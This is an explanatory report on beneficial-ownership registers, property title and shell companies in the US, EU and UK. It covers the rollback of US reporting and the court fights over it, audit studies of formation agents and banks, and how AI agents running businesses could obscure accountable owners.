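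Critics say that the exemption mostly helps the people the Act was meant to catch. Scott Greytak of the campaign group Transparency International U.S. called the result a blueprint for drug cartels, and the head of the National District Attorneys Association said prosecutors had lost an indispensable tool. In its 2026 risk assessment, the government justified the narrower rule by citing the heightened danger from foreign criminals. The FACT Coalition, another campaign group, objects that foreign criminals commonly use American companies, which are now exempt. This objection is hard to answer, because if the danger comes from foreigners, reporting should depend on the owner's nationality. Yet the French owner in the second example above can avoid reporting altogether by forming the company in Delaware.

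The retreat may also harm the United States diplomatically. The Financial Action Task Force rated the country non-compliant with its standard on companies in 2016 and raised the rating in 2024, largely because of the Act. The Task Force is now evaluating the country again, and the FACT Coalition warns that the Task Force may censure the retreat.

On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to strike down both the interim and the final rule. They argue that "the executive branch cannot repeal a law by rulemaking" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*). On this view, a power to exempt classes of companies does not extend to exempting nearly all of them. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) adds the complaint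 that FinCEN did not properly consult the two officials whose agreement it needed. The plaintiffs include Delaware, which does not require LLCs to name their owners in its own registry.

The states object separately to the deletion. The Act requires FinCEN to keep each report for at least five years after the company terminates, and they argue that being exempted by FinCEN does not count as termination. They also rely on the Federal Records Act, which forbids agencies to destroy records without the national archivist's approval. This part of the case is more urgent because a court or a later administration could restore the duty to report but not the deleted reports, and companies that have since dissolved would never file again. The states have asked the court to stop the deletion in the meantime. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership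 Reporting Rule* (2026), it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting reports. The lawsuit does not change anyone's duties for now.

### How the EU closed its registers to the public

European countries have continued to collect the information but have argued about who may see it. The EU's 2015 directive required every member state to set up a central register of beneficial owners. The authorities and banks carrying out checks could use it, but anyone else had to show a "legitimate interest". A 2018 directive opened the registers to any member of the public.

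Challenges to Luxembourg's register by a company, Sovim, and a businessman known in the proceedings as WM reached the EU's Court of Justice. WM feared that publicity would expose him and his family to fraud, kidnapping and blackmail. In *WM and Sovim* (2022) the Court held that general public access was invalid. Anyone with an internet connection could learn about a person's wealth and investments, keep the information and pass it on, which the Court considered a serious interference with the rights to private life and data protection. It accepted that transparency helps prevent money laundering, but did not think access for everyone was strictly necessary, since fighting money laundering is mainly a job for the authorities and for the banks and other firms that must check their customers.

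The Commission had defended open access partly by arguing that "legitimate interest" was hard to define. The Court replied that this difficulty did not justify giving the general public access. It added that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries nevertheless closed their registers to the public within days. Journalists who had relied on the registers had to apply for access in each country separately, and the rules for doing so varied or did not yet exist.

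A 2024 directive replaced this patchwork with common rules, which member states had to bring into force by 10 July 2026. It lists groups that the registers must treat as having a legitimate interest, including journalists, academics and campaigners whose work is connected with fighting financial crime. They do not have to justify each search, but the register checks who they are and what they do, normally within 12 working days.

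The list also includes people who are likely to do business with a company and want to be sure that the deal has no link to money laundering. The lamp supplier could apply to find out who is behind a European shop before shipping 200 lamps on credit, but it would need to be concerned about crime, not just about being paid. It probably wouldn't apply for an ordinary order, and an AI agent placing orders at several suppliers a night would have finished long before the supplier heard back from a register.

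The same directive gives those in charge of the registers more power to check what companies file, including by inspecting their premises. The EU has moved towards registers that fewer people can read but that should be more accurate.

### The UK's public register

The UK launched its register of people with significant control in 2016 and has kept it public. The Court of Justice's judgment does not bind the UK, which had already left the EU. Anyone can search the register online for free, without giving a reason. It shows a controller's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, official address and the nature of their control. Shareholdings appear in bands, starting at more than 25% but not more than 50%. The register leaves out the same private details as it does for directors, and people at serious risk of violence or intimidation can apply to have the rest withheld.

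These exceptions address only part of WM's complaint. A rich person who can't point to a specific threat must still let strangers see which companies they control. In return, the lamp supplier or its software can look up a British customer in a couple of minutes. An open register also has far more readers who might notice a false entry, although they cannot correct it themselves and it can stay in place for years.

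Companies listed on a main UK market do not report their controllers to the British register, because stock-market rules already make large shareholders disclose their stakes. Foreign companies do not report to it either. If Harbour Lamps were a Delaware company selling to customers in Manchester, its owner would not appear on the register. It would have to name its beneficial owners in the UK only if it acquired land there, under a separate scheme for overseas entities.

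## Holding property: whose name is on the title

Finally, the shop needs a storeroom, which somebody has to own or rent. An owner has rights against other people, such as the right to keep them out of the building, and duties, such as paying property tax and keeping the roof from falling on passers-by. Software cannot own a storeroom, a van or a lamp because it is not a person, and bills in some American states would make this explicit, but it can still have a great deal of power over all three.

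### Title, possession and control

Title is the legal right to a thing. Possession means holding it as one's own or under a right such as a lease. Control is the practical power to decide what happens to it. Suppose a landlord lets the storeroom to Harbour Lamps for three years, and the shop's AI agent sets the code for the electronic lock. The landlord has title to the building. Harbour Lamps has possession under its lease, which is also a property right. The agent has control, because nobody can get in without the code, but it has no rights. If it locks out a repairman whom the lease allows in, the landlord's claim is against Harbour Lamps.

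Courts protect possession even when the possessor has no title. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to give them back. The boy won, because a finder has a better right than anyone except the true owner. Software could not win such a case, because possession requires an intention to keep others out, and a court would presumably treat whatever a machine holds as possessed by its user.

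An agent can do a lot of damage with property it controls, even if it doesn't hold title. For example, an agent with the login to its owner's share-dealing account can sell every share in it. If the owner gave the agent the login for trading, the buyers will usually keep the shares, for much the same reasons that the owner had to pay for the lamps.

### Where ownership depends on a name

For some assets, the owner's name has to appear in a record. For others, nobody needs to write it down.

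| Asset | Record | What the record does |
|---|---|---|
| Land in England and Wales | HM Land Registry's register | Gives the buyer legal title, which passes only on registration |
| Land in the United States | Usually a county's file of deeds | Protects the buyer against later claims, though the deed itself passes title |
| Registered shares | The company's list of shareholders | Shows whom the company treats as a shareholder, who may be a nominee |
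| A van in the UK | The government's vehicle register | Names the keeper, who need not be the owner |
| A van in most US states | A certificate of title | Names the owner |
| Lamps and most other goods | None | Not applicable |
| Bitcoin and similar assets | A blockchain | Shows which address holds the coins, but not whose address it is |

Software can control digital assets more completely than any other kind of property. Whoever has the secret key to an address can send its coins elsewhere, and an AI agent can generate a key that no human ever sees. A UK Act of 2025 confirmed that such an asset can be property even though it is neither a physical object nor a claim against somebody, but left the courts to decide who owns any particular coin. Many American states have adopted a uniform law under which a "person" has control of a digital asset if they can use it, transfer it and stop others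 from doing so. They must also be able to identify themselves as having those powers, but they can do this with a cryptographic key instead of a name.

If the shop takes payment in bitcoin and only the agent knows the key, the coins probably still belong to Harbour Lamps, because the agent collected them on its behalf. But a creditor with a court judgment would find them much harder to reach than a building. A court can have land sold and the buyer registered without the owner's cooperation, but it can't move bitcoin without the key, and it can order only a person to hand over the key.

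### What a land registry records about a company

The registered owner of land in England and Wales is called the "proprietor". When a company is the proprietor, the register shows its name, its company number, an address for letters and often the price it paid. The register does not list the company's shareholders or directors, or the beneficiaries of any trust. Anyone can buy a copy of an entry for a few pounds.

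If the company on the title is British, a neighbour can look up its directors and controllers at Companies House. If it is from Jersey or the British Virgin Islands, the neighbour used to be able to find only the company's name. In the United States, a search can still reveal only the name. If Harbour Lamps bought a house in Ohio, the deed would name the LLC, and Delaware's registry does not list the LLC's members.

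### The Register of Overseas Entities

Parliament created the UK's Register of Overseas Entities in 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An overseas entity that buys, sells or transfers UK property must register, give details of its beneficial owners or managing officers, and update them every year, according to Companies House's *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026). A UK-regulated agent, such as a solicitor, must verify the information, as Companies House's *Register of Overseas Entities approach to enforcement* explains. In England and Wales the duty extends to land that the entity bought as far back as 1999. It covers freeholds and leases of more than seven years, so Harbour Lamps could rent a storeroom in Manchester for three years without registering, but would have to register to buy one.

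The most useful sanction works through the land registries. HM Land Registry will not record an entity as the new owner without the identification number it gets by registering. According to Hamlins' *Register of Overseas Entities*, an unregistered entity also cannot sell, lease or mortgage its UK land. Failing to register, failing to update and filing false information are offences.

To measure compliance, Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026) matched Land Registry data for England and Wales with the register. Offshore companies own nearly 100,000 properties there, worth very roughly £460 billion. The results were as follows:

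- in 56% of cases the register clearly showed a real beneficial owner
- in 21% it named only trustees
- in 10% the entity had declared that it had no beneficial owner
- in 8% the entity did not appear to have registered
- in 5% it named another foreign company instead of a human.

Some of these entries are lawful. A building that belongs to a widely held pension fund may have no human owner with more than 25%, and a misspelt name can make a registered company look unregistered. But Tax Policy Associates think most of the missing names result from breaches. They found trust companies that had registered as their own beneficial owners, which is impossible. They contrast these with the investment firm Blackstone, which considered who really had influence over it and named its chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, as the beneficial owner of over 1,000 properties.

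Blocking transactions seems to have increased registration. Only 1% of buyers in 2025 had failed to register, compared with 9% of those who bought before 2023. But the proportion declaring no beneficial owner rose from 9% to 19% over the same period. The land registry can check only that an entity has a registration number, not that the information it gave to get one is true.

By contrast, *Foreign Companies* (McDougall, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, reported that Companies House had found no cases of beneficial-ownership non-compliance in 2025 and had therefore issued no penalties. McDougall pointed out that an entity unable to identify its beneficial owners may give its managing officers instead. An entry that lists no beneficial owners then looks complete, so a registry that checks only for completeness will find nothing wrong. The answer is therefore weak evidence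 that the entries are true.

Companies House pursues entities that fail to register or update their registration. Greenberg Traurig's *Cleaning House* mentions several thousand warning notices, and Scottish Financial News' *Register Of Overseas Entities* reports 444 fines since January 2023, with only 3% collected.

Trusts are the main point of dispute. Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023), in *Catch Me If You Can*, found that at least 27% of overseas entities were part of a trust structure. According to LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous*, the same researchers attributed 87% of the missing or inaccessible information to the government's choices about what the law should cover rather than to rule-breaking. Tax Policy Associates reply that the person who sets up a trust usually sends the trustees a non-binding "letter of wishes", which they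 nearly always follow. They argue that this is significant influence, so that person belongs on the register. That seems right when a trustee always does as asked, but outsiders can't tell from the register which trustees do.

The public register also shows less than the registry holds. Entities must give Companies House information about the trusts behind them, and officials can use it even though the register doesn't display it. Since 31 August 2025, members of the public have been able to apply for this information under regulations that Norton Rose Fulbright's *Register of Overseas Entities July 2025 update* (2025) describes. When an entry names only a trustee, an investigator may therefore still be able to find out who is behind the trust, even if a neighbour reading the register cannot.

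Even a register with gaps may deter some buyers. *The end of Londongrad?* (2023) tested whether purchases by companies from places with a high risk of illicit money changed when the government announced the law. Purchases by companies based in tax havens fell sharply and stayed lower. The researchers could not know how many of those buyers had anything to hide, and some may have switched to buying through British companies.

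### The American rule on cash purchases of homes

House buyers have to pass a bank's identity checks only if they borrow from the bank, and American closing agents have had no similar general duty to find out who is behind a company. In 2016 FinCEN began ordering title insurers in certain cities to report expensive cash purchases by companies, and in 2024 it adopted a national rule with no minimum price.

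The rule applied when a company or trust acquired a home for one to four families, or land for building one, without a loan from a lender required to run anti-money-laundering checks. *What Is Going on with FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?* (Granwell and Titens, 2026) counts 111 fields in the report, including each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, home address and citizenship. The report would have gone to a database open to law enforcement and other authorities but not to the public. The rule did not cover commercial buildings, so it would not have applied to the storeroom.

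The duty to report fell on the professional who performed the highest-ranked of seven functions. The closing agent ranked first, followed by whoever prepared the closing statement, whoever filed the deed, and so on down to whoever drafted the deed. The professional could rely on the buyer's account of its beneficial owners if the buyer or its representative certified it in writing and the professional knew of no reason to doubt it. If no business performed any of the seven functions, nobody had to report. An LLC whose own AI agent drafted the deed, moved the money and filed the papers might therefore have bought a house without anyone having to report it, unless the firm that supplied the software counted as such a business.

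The rule is not in force. FinCEN postponed reporting until 1 March 2026, and on 19 March the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the rule down nationwide in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026). FinCEN had relied mainly on its power to require reports of "any suspicious transaction". It argued that cash purchases by companies and trusts are suspicious as a class, partly because about 42% of the purchases reported under its earlier orders involved people or companies that had also been the subject of a suspicious activity report.

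Judge Jeremy Kernodle was not persuaded. The 42% came from places and price ranges that FinCEN had chosen to monitor, and banks may report too much out of caution. People also have ordinary reasons to pay cash, such as saving interest, and to hold a house through an LLC, such as limiting their liability. FinCEN expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year, and the judge did not accept that all those sales were suspicious. FinCEN also relied on its power to make businesses maintain "procedures", including for reporting. The judge held that this power let FinCEN regulate how businesses report, but not create a new duty to report.

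The objection to the 42% figure is fair, but it concerns the wording of the statute more than the merits of the rule. Congress could meet it by authorising the reports directly. The judge also noted, from the plaintiff's evidence, that cash buyers nearly always pay from an account at a bank with its own anti-money-laundering programme. That only helps an investigator who already knows which bank to ask, not one who starts with a house and wants to find out who owns it.

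Other courts have disagreed. A federal court in Florida held in February 2026 that the statute did authorise the rule. Another in Lubbock, Texas, found it constitutional, a question that Kernodle did not need to reach. A fourth case, in Puerto Rico, is on hold. The government has appealed against Kernodle's decision and filed its brief in August (MLex, *US judge 'misapplied' statutory interpretation in real estate rule, FinCEN says*, 2026). The losing side in the Florida case has also appealed, with support from the American Land Title Association (2026). While Kernodle's order stands, nobody has to file a report or faces liability for not filing one, according to FinCEN's *Residential Real Estate Newsroom*.

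A Delaware LLC that buys a house for cash now leaves little information beyond its name in the county's records, though any American bank it uses should know who owns the LLC.

### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiary

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take the trustee to court if the trustee misuses the property. If the shop's owner instead puts the storeroom and some money into a trust whose only purpose is to keep the lamp-selling software running, no human is meant to benefit.

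English law would normally treat this trust as void because nobody could enforce it. The main exception is for charities, since the Attorney General can act for them, and there are smaller exceptions for pets and graves. Jersey, however, allows such trusts if they have an "enforcer", someone responsible for holding the trustee to the purpose. Delaware also allows them, and a court can appoint someone to enforce the trust if its founding document names nobody. Many other American states allow them for a limited period, often 21 years.

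If the trust is valid, the trustee holds title to the property and must be a person. A visitor who trips on a broken stair there sues the trustee. An English trustee is personally liable but can normally recover the cost from the trust's assets, while many American statutes let the visitor recover only from those assets unless the trustee was at fault. If the trustee dies or resigns, a court can appoint a replacement.

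There is always somebody to sue, but it may be a trust company that knows little about the software. FinCEN's rule would have covered a trust "for a specified purpose", and it counted any human trustee as a beneficial owner. In the UK, an entry naming only the trustee would be correct in this case, provided the shop's former owner had stopped giving instructions.

### When the corporate owner no longer exists

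Companies sometimes end because nobody did the paperwork. The UK registry can strike off a company that stops filing, and Delaware cancels an LLC left without a registered agent. The shop's agent might keep selling lamps for months after the company has ended.

When a British company dissolves, its remaining property passes automatically to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. This includes its bank balance, its stock and any leases, but not anything it held on trust for someone else. The Crown can disclaim property that would cost more to keep than it is worth, such as polluted land.

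The Crown does not take on the company's debts, and nobody can sue a dissolved company. An unpaid supplier can ask a court to restore the company to the register, normally within six years, and an injured person can do so at any time. If the court restores it, the law treats the company as if it had never dissolved, so the supplier can sue it and the Crown must hand back the property or its value. The supplier might also sue whoever kept the agent running in the meantime, arguing that this person was buying the lamps on their own account.

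Delaware's LLC Act does not name a new owner for property that an LLC still held when the state cancelled its certificate, and there is no Crown to take it, so title may be uncertain for a while. A creditor can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver to collect the property and pay the debts. If the LLC lost its certificate because it had no registered agent, its members can instead revive it by filing a form and paying what it owes the state. A creditor can then sue it as before.

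All of these remedies work only if somebody can get control of the property. The Crown can sell a dissolved company's storeroom because the Land Registry will register the buyer. If the company also had bitcoin, the Crown owns that too but can't spend it without the key. If only the software has the key, it can keep paying suppliers with coins it has never owned.

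## Shell companies and nominees: how the human is lost from view

A company's name on a deed or bank account leads to an accountable human only if somebody can find out who is behind the company. Shell companies and nominees can prevent this, although most people who use them probably have lawful reasons.

### Shells, nominees and their relatives

A shell company exists in law but has no significant business and no staff who make or sell anything. *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, puts the usual price at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. They believe that a large majority of shells serve lawful purposes, though they give no count. For example, a landlord may put each building in a separate company so that a lawsuit over one does not endanger the others, or two manufacturers may form a company for a joint venture that has not started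 trading.

A nominee lends a name, as Ruth did when she held her brother Sam's shares. Stockbrokers commonly hold their clients' shares through a nominee company because it makes trading quicker. A director can also be a nominee. For example, an employee of a formation agent, a firm that sets up companies for clients, may serve as the first director for a day until the client takes over. In the UK, a nominee director owes the company the same duties as any other director, whatever the private arrangement.

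A holding company, which owns shares in other companies, may be a shell, but many have a head office and hundreds of employees. In a trust, which is not a company, the trustee must use the property for the beneficiaries or the trust's purpose, whereas a nominee mostly follows instructions. A front has a real business, such as a restaurant, that disguises something else, such as drug money. Harbour Lamps, which sells lamps, would become a shell if it stopped trading but kept its bank account.

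### How the trail breaks

Suppose a faulty lamp burns down a customer's house, and the customer wants to know who is behind Harbour Lamps. If a second company owns the LLC and a third owns the second, the customer has to find out who owns each of the three, and the search ends if any one owner can't be identified. Extra layers therefore weaken the premise that someone learns which human is behind an entity. A foreign company in the chain also weakens the premise that a court or regulator can find that human, because police powers mostly stop at the border and investigators have to ask another country's authorities for help and wait.

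When a company uses a nominee, a search for the person behind it may find the nominee instead. If the registry accepts whatever people file, the name may be made up, and the search does not reveal any real person.

In December 2009 a search of a cargo plane in Bangkok turned up North Korean weapons bound for Iran, in breach of international sanctions. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane. The company's director, Lu Zhang, was a real person, and a New Zealand court convicted her of 74 counts of giving a false address. According to Findley, Nielson and Sharman's book *Global Shell Games*, the court soon discharged her because she clearly knew nothing about any other crime. GT Group, the agent that formed the company, had otherwise acted legally under New Zealand law. It had also formed companies that laundered money for Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel.

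### 7,466 emails asking for a company

Around 2010 and 2011, Findley and colleagues tried to measure how often formation agents fail to identify their customers. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Nearly half of the agents were American. The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. They asked about the price in every email, and in nearly all of them they also asked what identity documents the agent would need.

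The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random, so that any systematic difference in the replies would come from the wording. In the placebo version, the consultant lived in one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden. In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned the international rule on identifying customers, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

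Two people classified each reply separately. To comply fully with the international standard, as the researchers interpreted it, an agent had to ask for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. In 48% of replies, the agent asked for less than that, including 22% in which the agent asked for no identity document.

The table gives the main results outside the separate American sample, as percentages of all the emails sent.

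| Version of the email | No reply | Refusal | Certified ID required | Lesser ID required | No ID required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Corruption | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Terrorism | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
| Mentions the rule | 48.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| Mentions penalties | 49.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 7.6 |
| Offers extra money | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 |

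Under international standards, agents should look harder at risky customers. Yet the consultant with the obvious corruption risk received about as many no-questions offers as the harmless consultant. Fewer agents asked the risky consultant for certified documents, which Findley and colleagues found especially worrying, but fewer agents replied to that consultant at all. Among those that replied, 33% wanted certified documents, against 34% for the harmless consultant, so agents seem to have ignored the risk rather than been laxer with the risky customer.

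The terrorism version did put agents off. More of them did not reply, and the share of emails that led to an offer without identification fell by more than a third.

Quoting the rule to agents made no significant difference, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. Threatening international penalties made no significant difference either. In the United States, however, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service cut no-questions offers from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails. The evidence is mixed for the researchers' conclusion that a significant proportion of agents will break the rules for money. Agents who were offered extra money asked for certified documents less often, but they also made fewer offers that required no documents. The second change could be due to chance.

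### Rich countries and tax havens

The researchers compared countries using the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of approaches needed to get an offer that requires no identification. The count is 1 divided by the share of all approaches that produce such an offer, so a share of 8.4% gives a count of about 12. A higher count means that a country's agents are harder to misuse. Tax havens scored 25.2, developing countries 12 and rich countries 7.8.

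American agents ignored 77% of the emails, but about 40% of those who replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Agents asked for certified documents in only ten of the American replies. Delaware's agents were among the weakest, though the state did not require them to verify customers until years later.

The havens probably did well because richer countries had pressed them to regulate their agents but had not done the same at home. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the agents' replies with a database of financial laws and found that places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more careful agents. The paper calls the relationship relatively strong, but the laws account for only about 17% of the variation between places, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as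 whether anyone enforces the laws.

The same paper reports a second round of about 5,400 emails in 2020 and 2021. After a decade of reform, 10% of emails led to an offer without identification, up from 8.7% in the first round. Demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, while refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Perhaps some careful agents had stopped dealing with foreign strangers. The list of agents had also changed between the rounds, and the authors consider the differences too small to support strong conclusions. Even so, it is hard to claim from these figures that agents had improved.

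Stronger enforcement may still change what agents do. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Financial Sanctions on Russia*, impersonated Russian officials who were on sanctions lists. UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) reports that in 2020 these names had about the same access to financial services as harmless ones, and that it took 14 emails on average to obtain an anonymous company with them. A few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the number had doubled. The officials had already been under sanctions for a decade, so the increase came from agents' closer attention to them.

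### The experiment on banks

A launderer with a shell company usually also needs a bank account, so the researchers tested banks next. They used companies they had actually formed, in an experiment that *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes in detail. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), there were 12 companies. The low-risk ones were in Australia and New Zealand, and others were in the UK, the United States, two tax havens and two countries with a reputation for corruption. To suggest a risk of terrorist financing, the researchers formed a trust in Pakistan and applied to form a company there, but the company's formation was still incomplete two years later.

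Research assistants emailed about 5,000 banks, generally three times each, asking to open an account and inquiring what documents the bank would need. The list covered every head office in the international payments network SWIFT and a random sample of branches. The assistants used their real names and gave no false information about the companies, but did not mention the study. They varied how much business the company had recently done, from $500,000 to $30 million, and in some emails said that the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy was so important. The banks answered 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7%.

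Before the experiment, 116 scholars of international political economy predicted that banks would respond strongly to risk, but the banks hardly responded to it. The Pakistani entities and the requests for secrecy led to more silence and refusals, but the other risks made little difference. When banks reacted, they turned the customer away instead of checking more carefully. The amount of business had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that banks knowingly accept dirty money when there is enough of it. The researchers think large banks follow fixed routines for new customers, which leave employees little room to judge risk.

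The researchers' later accounts are slightly less critical of the banks. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) still say that the rules "don't work", but Findley and colleagues call banks "moderately responsive to risk" and the effects small in the abstract published with their data.

About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say that these had to belong to the company's real owner. Some banks implied, or said outright, that the representative's passport would do, which would let a nominee use their own. This seems more troubling than the finding about risk, because a bank that checked every customer equally thoroughly would also look insensitive to risk but would do little harm.

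### What an email can show

These experiments measure what a firm tells a stranger it will require, which may differ from what it does later. BYU News' *No ID needed to form shell company, study finds* notes that no transactions took place in the first experiment. An agent who asked for nothing by email might have wanted a passport before accepting payment, and a bank might have asked about the owner when it sent the application form. The experiments could also overstate how strict firms are, since a firm that demands a passport may accept a forged one. Emails also cannot show how banks treat customers who visit a branch, or what banks notice once an account is in use.

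One small test did involve real companies. Sharman recounts in Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* that in 2012 a National Public Radio journalist formed a company called Unbelizable in Belize and another called Delawho? in Delaware. Of the two firms that set them up, only the one in Belize asked for identification. Two companies are weak evidence, but the result agrees with the emails.

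Most of the firms that left the emails unanswered did so for reasons unrelated to risk. The researchers wrote again to the formation agents who had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers, and more than 90% ignored this too. About three-quarters of the banks had failed to answer a harmless question before the experiment began. The results describe the minority of firms that answer strangers' emails, but those are also the firms that a criminal working by email would end up using.

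### What corruption cases add

The experiments involved no real criminals. The best-known study of actual cases is *The Puppet Masters* (2011), from the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative (StAR), a partnership between the World Bank and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. According to a StAR fact sheet (2021), the researchers documented 150 cases of large-scale corruption since 1980 involving senior public officials. They also interviewed investigators, surveyed laws and posed as customers of company formation agents.

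According to Sharman's blog post *Global Shell Games*, StAR examined 213 corruption cases. In 150 of them, about 70%, people used shell companies or, more rarely, trusts to launder a total of $56.4 billion.

The World Bank's *Greater transparency needed to uncover flows of criminal funds* (2011) concluded that most large-scale corruption involves legal entities that conceal who owns the proceeds. This is true of the cases StAR found, but they exclude officials whose companies were never connected to anyone, so the study may understate how well shell companies conceal ownership. It also cannot show what share of shell companies are criminal, because it started with corrupt officials rather than companies.

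### How accurate are the registers?

The UK register is the easiest to study because anyone can search it. Its entries have included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* mentions a director called Darth Vader. Stolen names and strangers' addresses are harder to spot, and Which?'s *Getting Companies House in order* says that false details leave police and debt collectors unable to trace the people responsible. People disputed the use of an address as a company's registered office 10,387 times in 2021–22, three times as often as three years before.

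Companies House acknowledges in *Then and now* (2025) that its inability to act on false information led to a rise in shell companies. In March 2024 it gained powers to question and remove suspect entries. Over the following year it challenged 100,400 companies, 82,600 of them about their registered office, according to Rocca's *Companies House claims new powers are yielding real world impact*. By January 2026 it had moved more than 140,000 companies to a default address, according to its *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026). The UK government's *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register* later put the number of addresses removed at 151,000.

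With about 5.5 million companies on the register in March 2026, that is nearly 3%. This isn't an error rate, because some of these companies have since left the register and the count includes only false addresses that somebody noticed. It also doesn't measure the accuracy of ownership information. Measuring the register's accuracy properly would require investigating a random sample of entries. When a member of the House of Lords asked how accurate the register was, the minister answered in March 2026 with measures such as up-to-date filings, verified identities and the number of corrections, according to Parallel Parliament's *Companies House* (2026), but a company with a nominee director can do well on all of these.

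Outside researchers have looked for suspicious patterns instead. *UK companies with no UK director* (Tax Policy Associates, May 2025) found 900,000 active companies whose directors all lived abroad. These were 17 times as likely to show signs of fraud as companies with at least one director in the UK. Such signs are not proof, and many of the 900,000 are surely ordinary foreign-owned businesses. Tax Policy Associates plausibly attribute the difference to enforcement, since a director in the UK risks a fine or prosecution for a false filing, while one abroad is out of reach in practice. They propose requiring every company to have a director or an accountable agent in the UK.

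The identity checks that began in November 2025 should make invented directors much rarer, though Spotlight on Corruption reports that 183,000 controlling shareholders had missed their deadline by May 2026. The checks will do less to stop the use of nominees, because nominees give their real identities.

### Do shells leave traces anyway?

Defenders of the present rules can reply that a shell company is seldom as anonymous as it looks. Someone, often a professional agent, formed it, and its money has to pass through a bank. An investigator who finds a useless name on the register can ask the agent and the bank instead. *The Puppet Masters* partly supports this. In most of its cases the money was in a bank account, and where the researchers could find ownership information, a professional intermediary had set up or managed the company.

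But an agent can hand over only the information it has collected. In reply to an earlier enquiry about confidentiality, one agent told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given." The 22% of replies that asked for no documents also suggest that some agents don't collect this information.

Banks are more likely to have a record, but it may name the wrong person. A 2011 survey by the British financial regulator, cited in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020), found that a third of banks had not established who really owned a corporate account even when the risk of money laundering was very high. The survey is old, and many banks have since paid large fines and tightened their procedures. American banks have had to ask companies to identify their beneficial owners since 2018.

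The same paper mentions that banks bought 15,600 shell companies from Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers in 2016. If the banks bought these for clients, they presumably knew who the clients were, but they had little reason to volunteer that information and were often in a different country from the investigator.

Even when someone traces a company to the right person, nothing may happen to that person. In July 2025 Tax Policy Associates described a series of fake banks registered at Companies House under the names of real ones. It had worked out that one man was responsible. A legitimate formation agent had set up one of the banks for him, although the fraud was obvious. He had faced no consequences and did it again each time someone caught him.

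The reply therefore holds where the law requires agents to identify their customers and somebody checks that they do. Several countries that regulate agents had near-perfect records in the first experiment. *Preventing the misuse of shell companies*, from the Norwegian research institute CMI, compares how the United States, the UK and the Seychelles approach the problem. The reply is weakest for a company that was formed where agents are unregulated, has no bank account, and holds a painting or some cryptocurrency. Because the United States no longer collects ownership reports from domestic companies, an American company of this kind may leave no official record of its owner.

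### When companies cost almost nothing to run

Shell companies were cheap long before AI agents existed. Some wholesale agents look after tens of thousands of companies, and one nominee may serve hundreds without knowing what they do or who owns them. The main limit on how many shells one customer can use has been the work of choosing agents, answering letters, filing annual statements and remembering which company owns what, and AI agents are good at that work.

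Nielson remarked of the Russian study that "emails are cheap to send", so even a doubling of the number needed was no great obstacle. A check that fails one time in twelve discourages a person who has to write every enquiry, but hardly affects software that can write thousands. In the first experiment, hundreds of agents offered to form a company, without identification, for fictitious consultants who were only a name and an email account. The agents would presumably have made the same offer to a program.

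There is little evidence so far that software is forming companies in large numbers, with or without an owner's instructions. What follows is prediction.

Long chains of companies would probably become more common, because maintaining each layer would take almost no labour, though government fees and agents' charges would remain. Some people have even imagined companies that copy themselves. Shells might also become harder to recognise. Banks and investigators look for signs of real business, such as a website, invoices and staff who answer questions, and software can supply all of these for a company that sells nothing. Investigators' software would improve too. It could compare millions of filings and detect that 300 supposedly unrelated companies filed the same wording within an hour, but it could not recover documents that an agent never collected.

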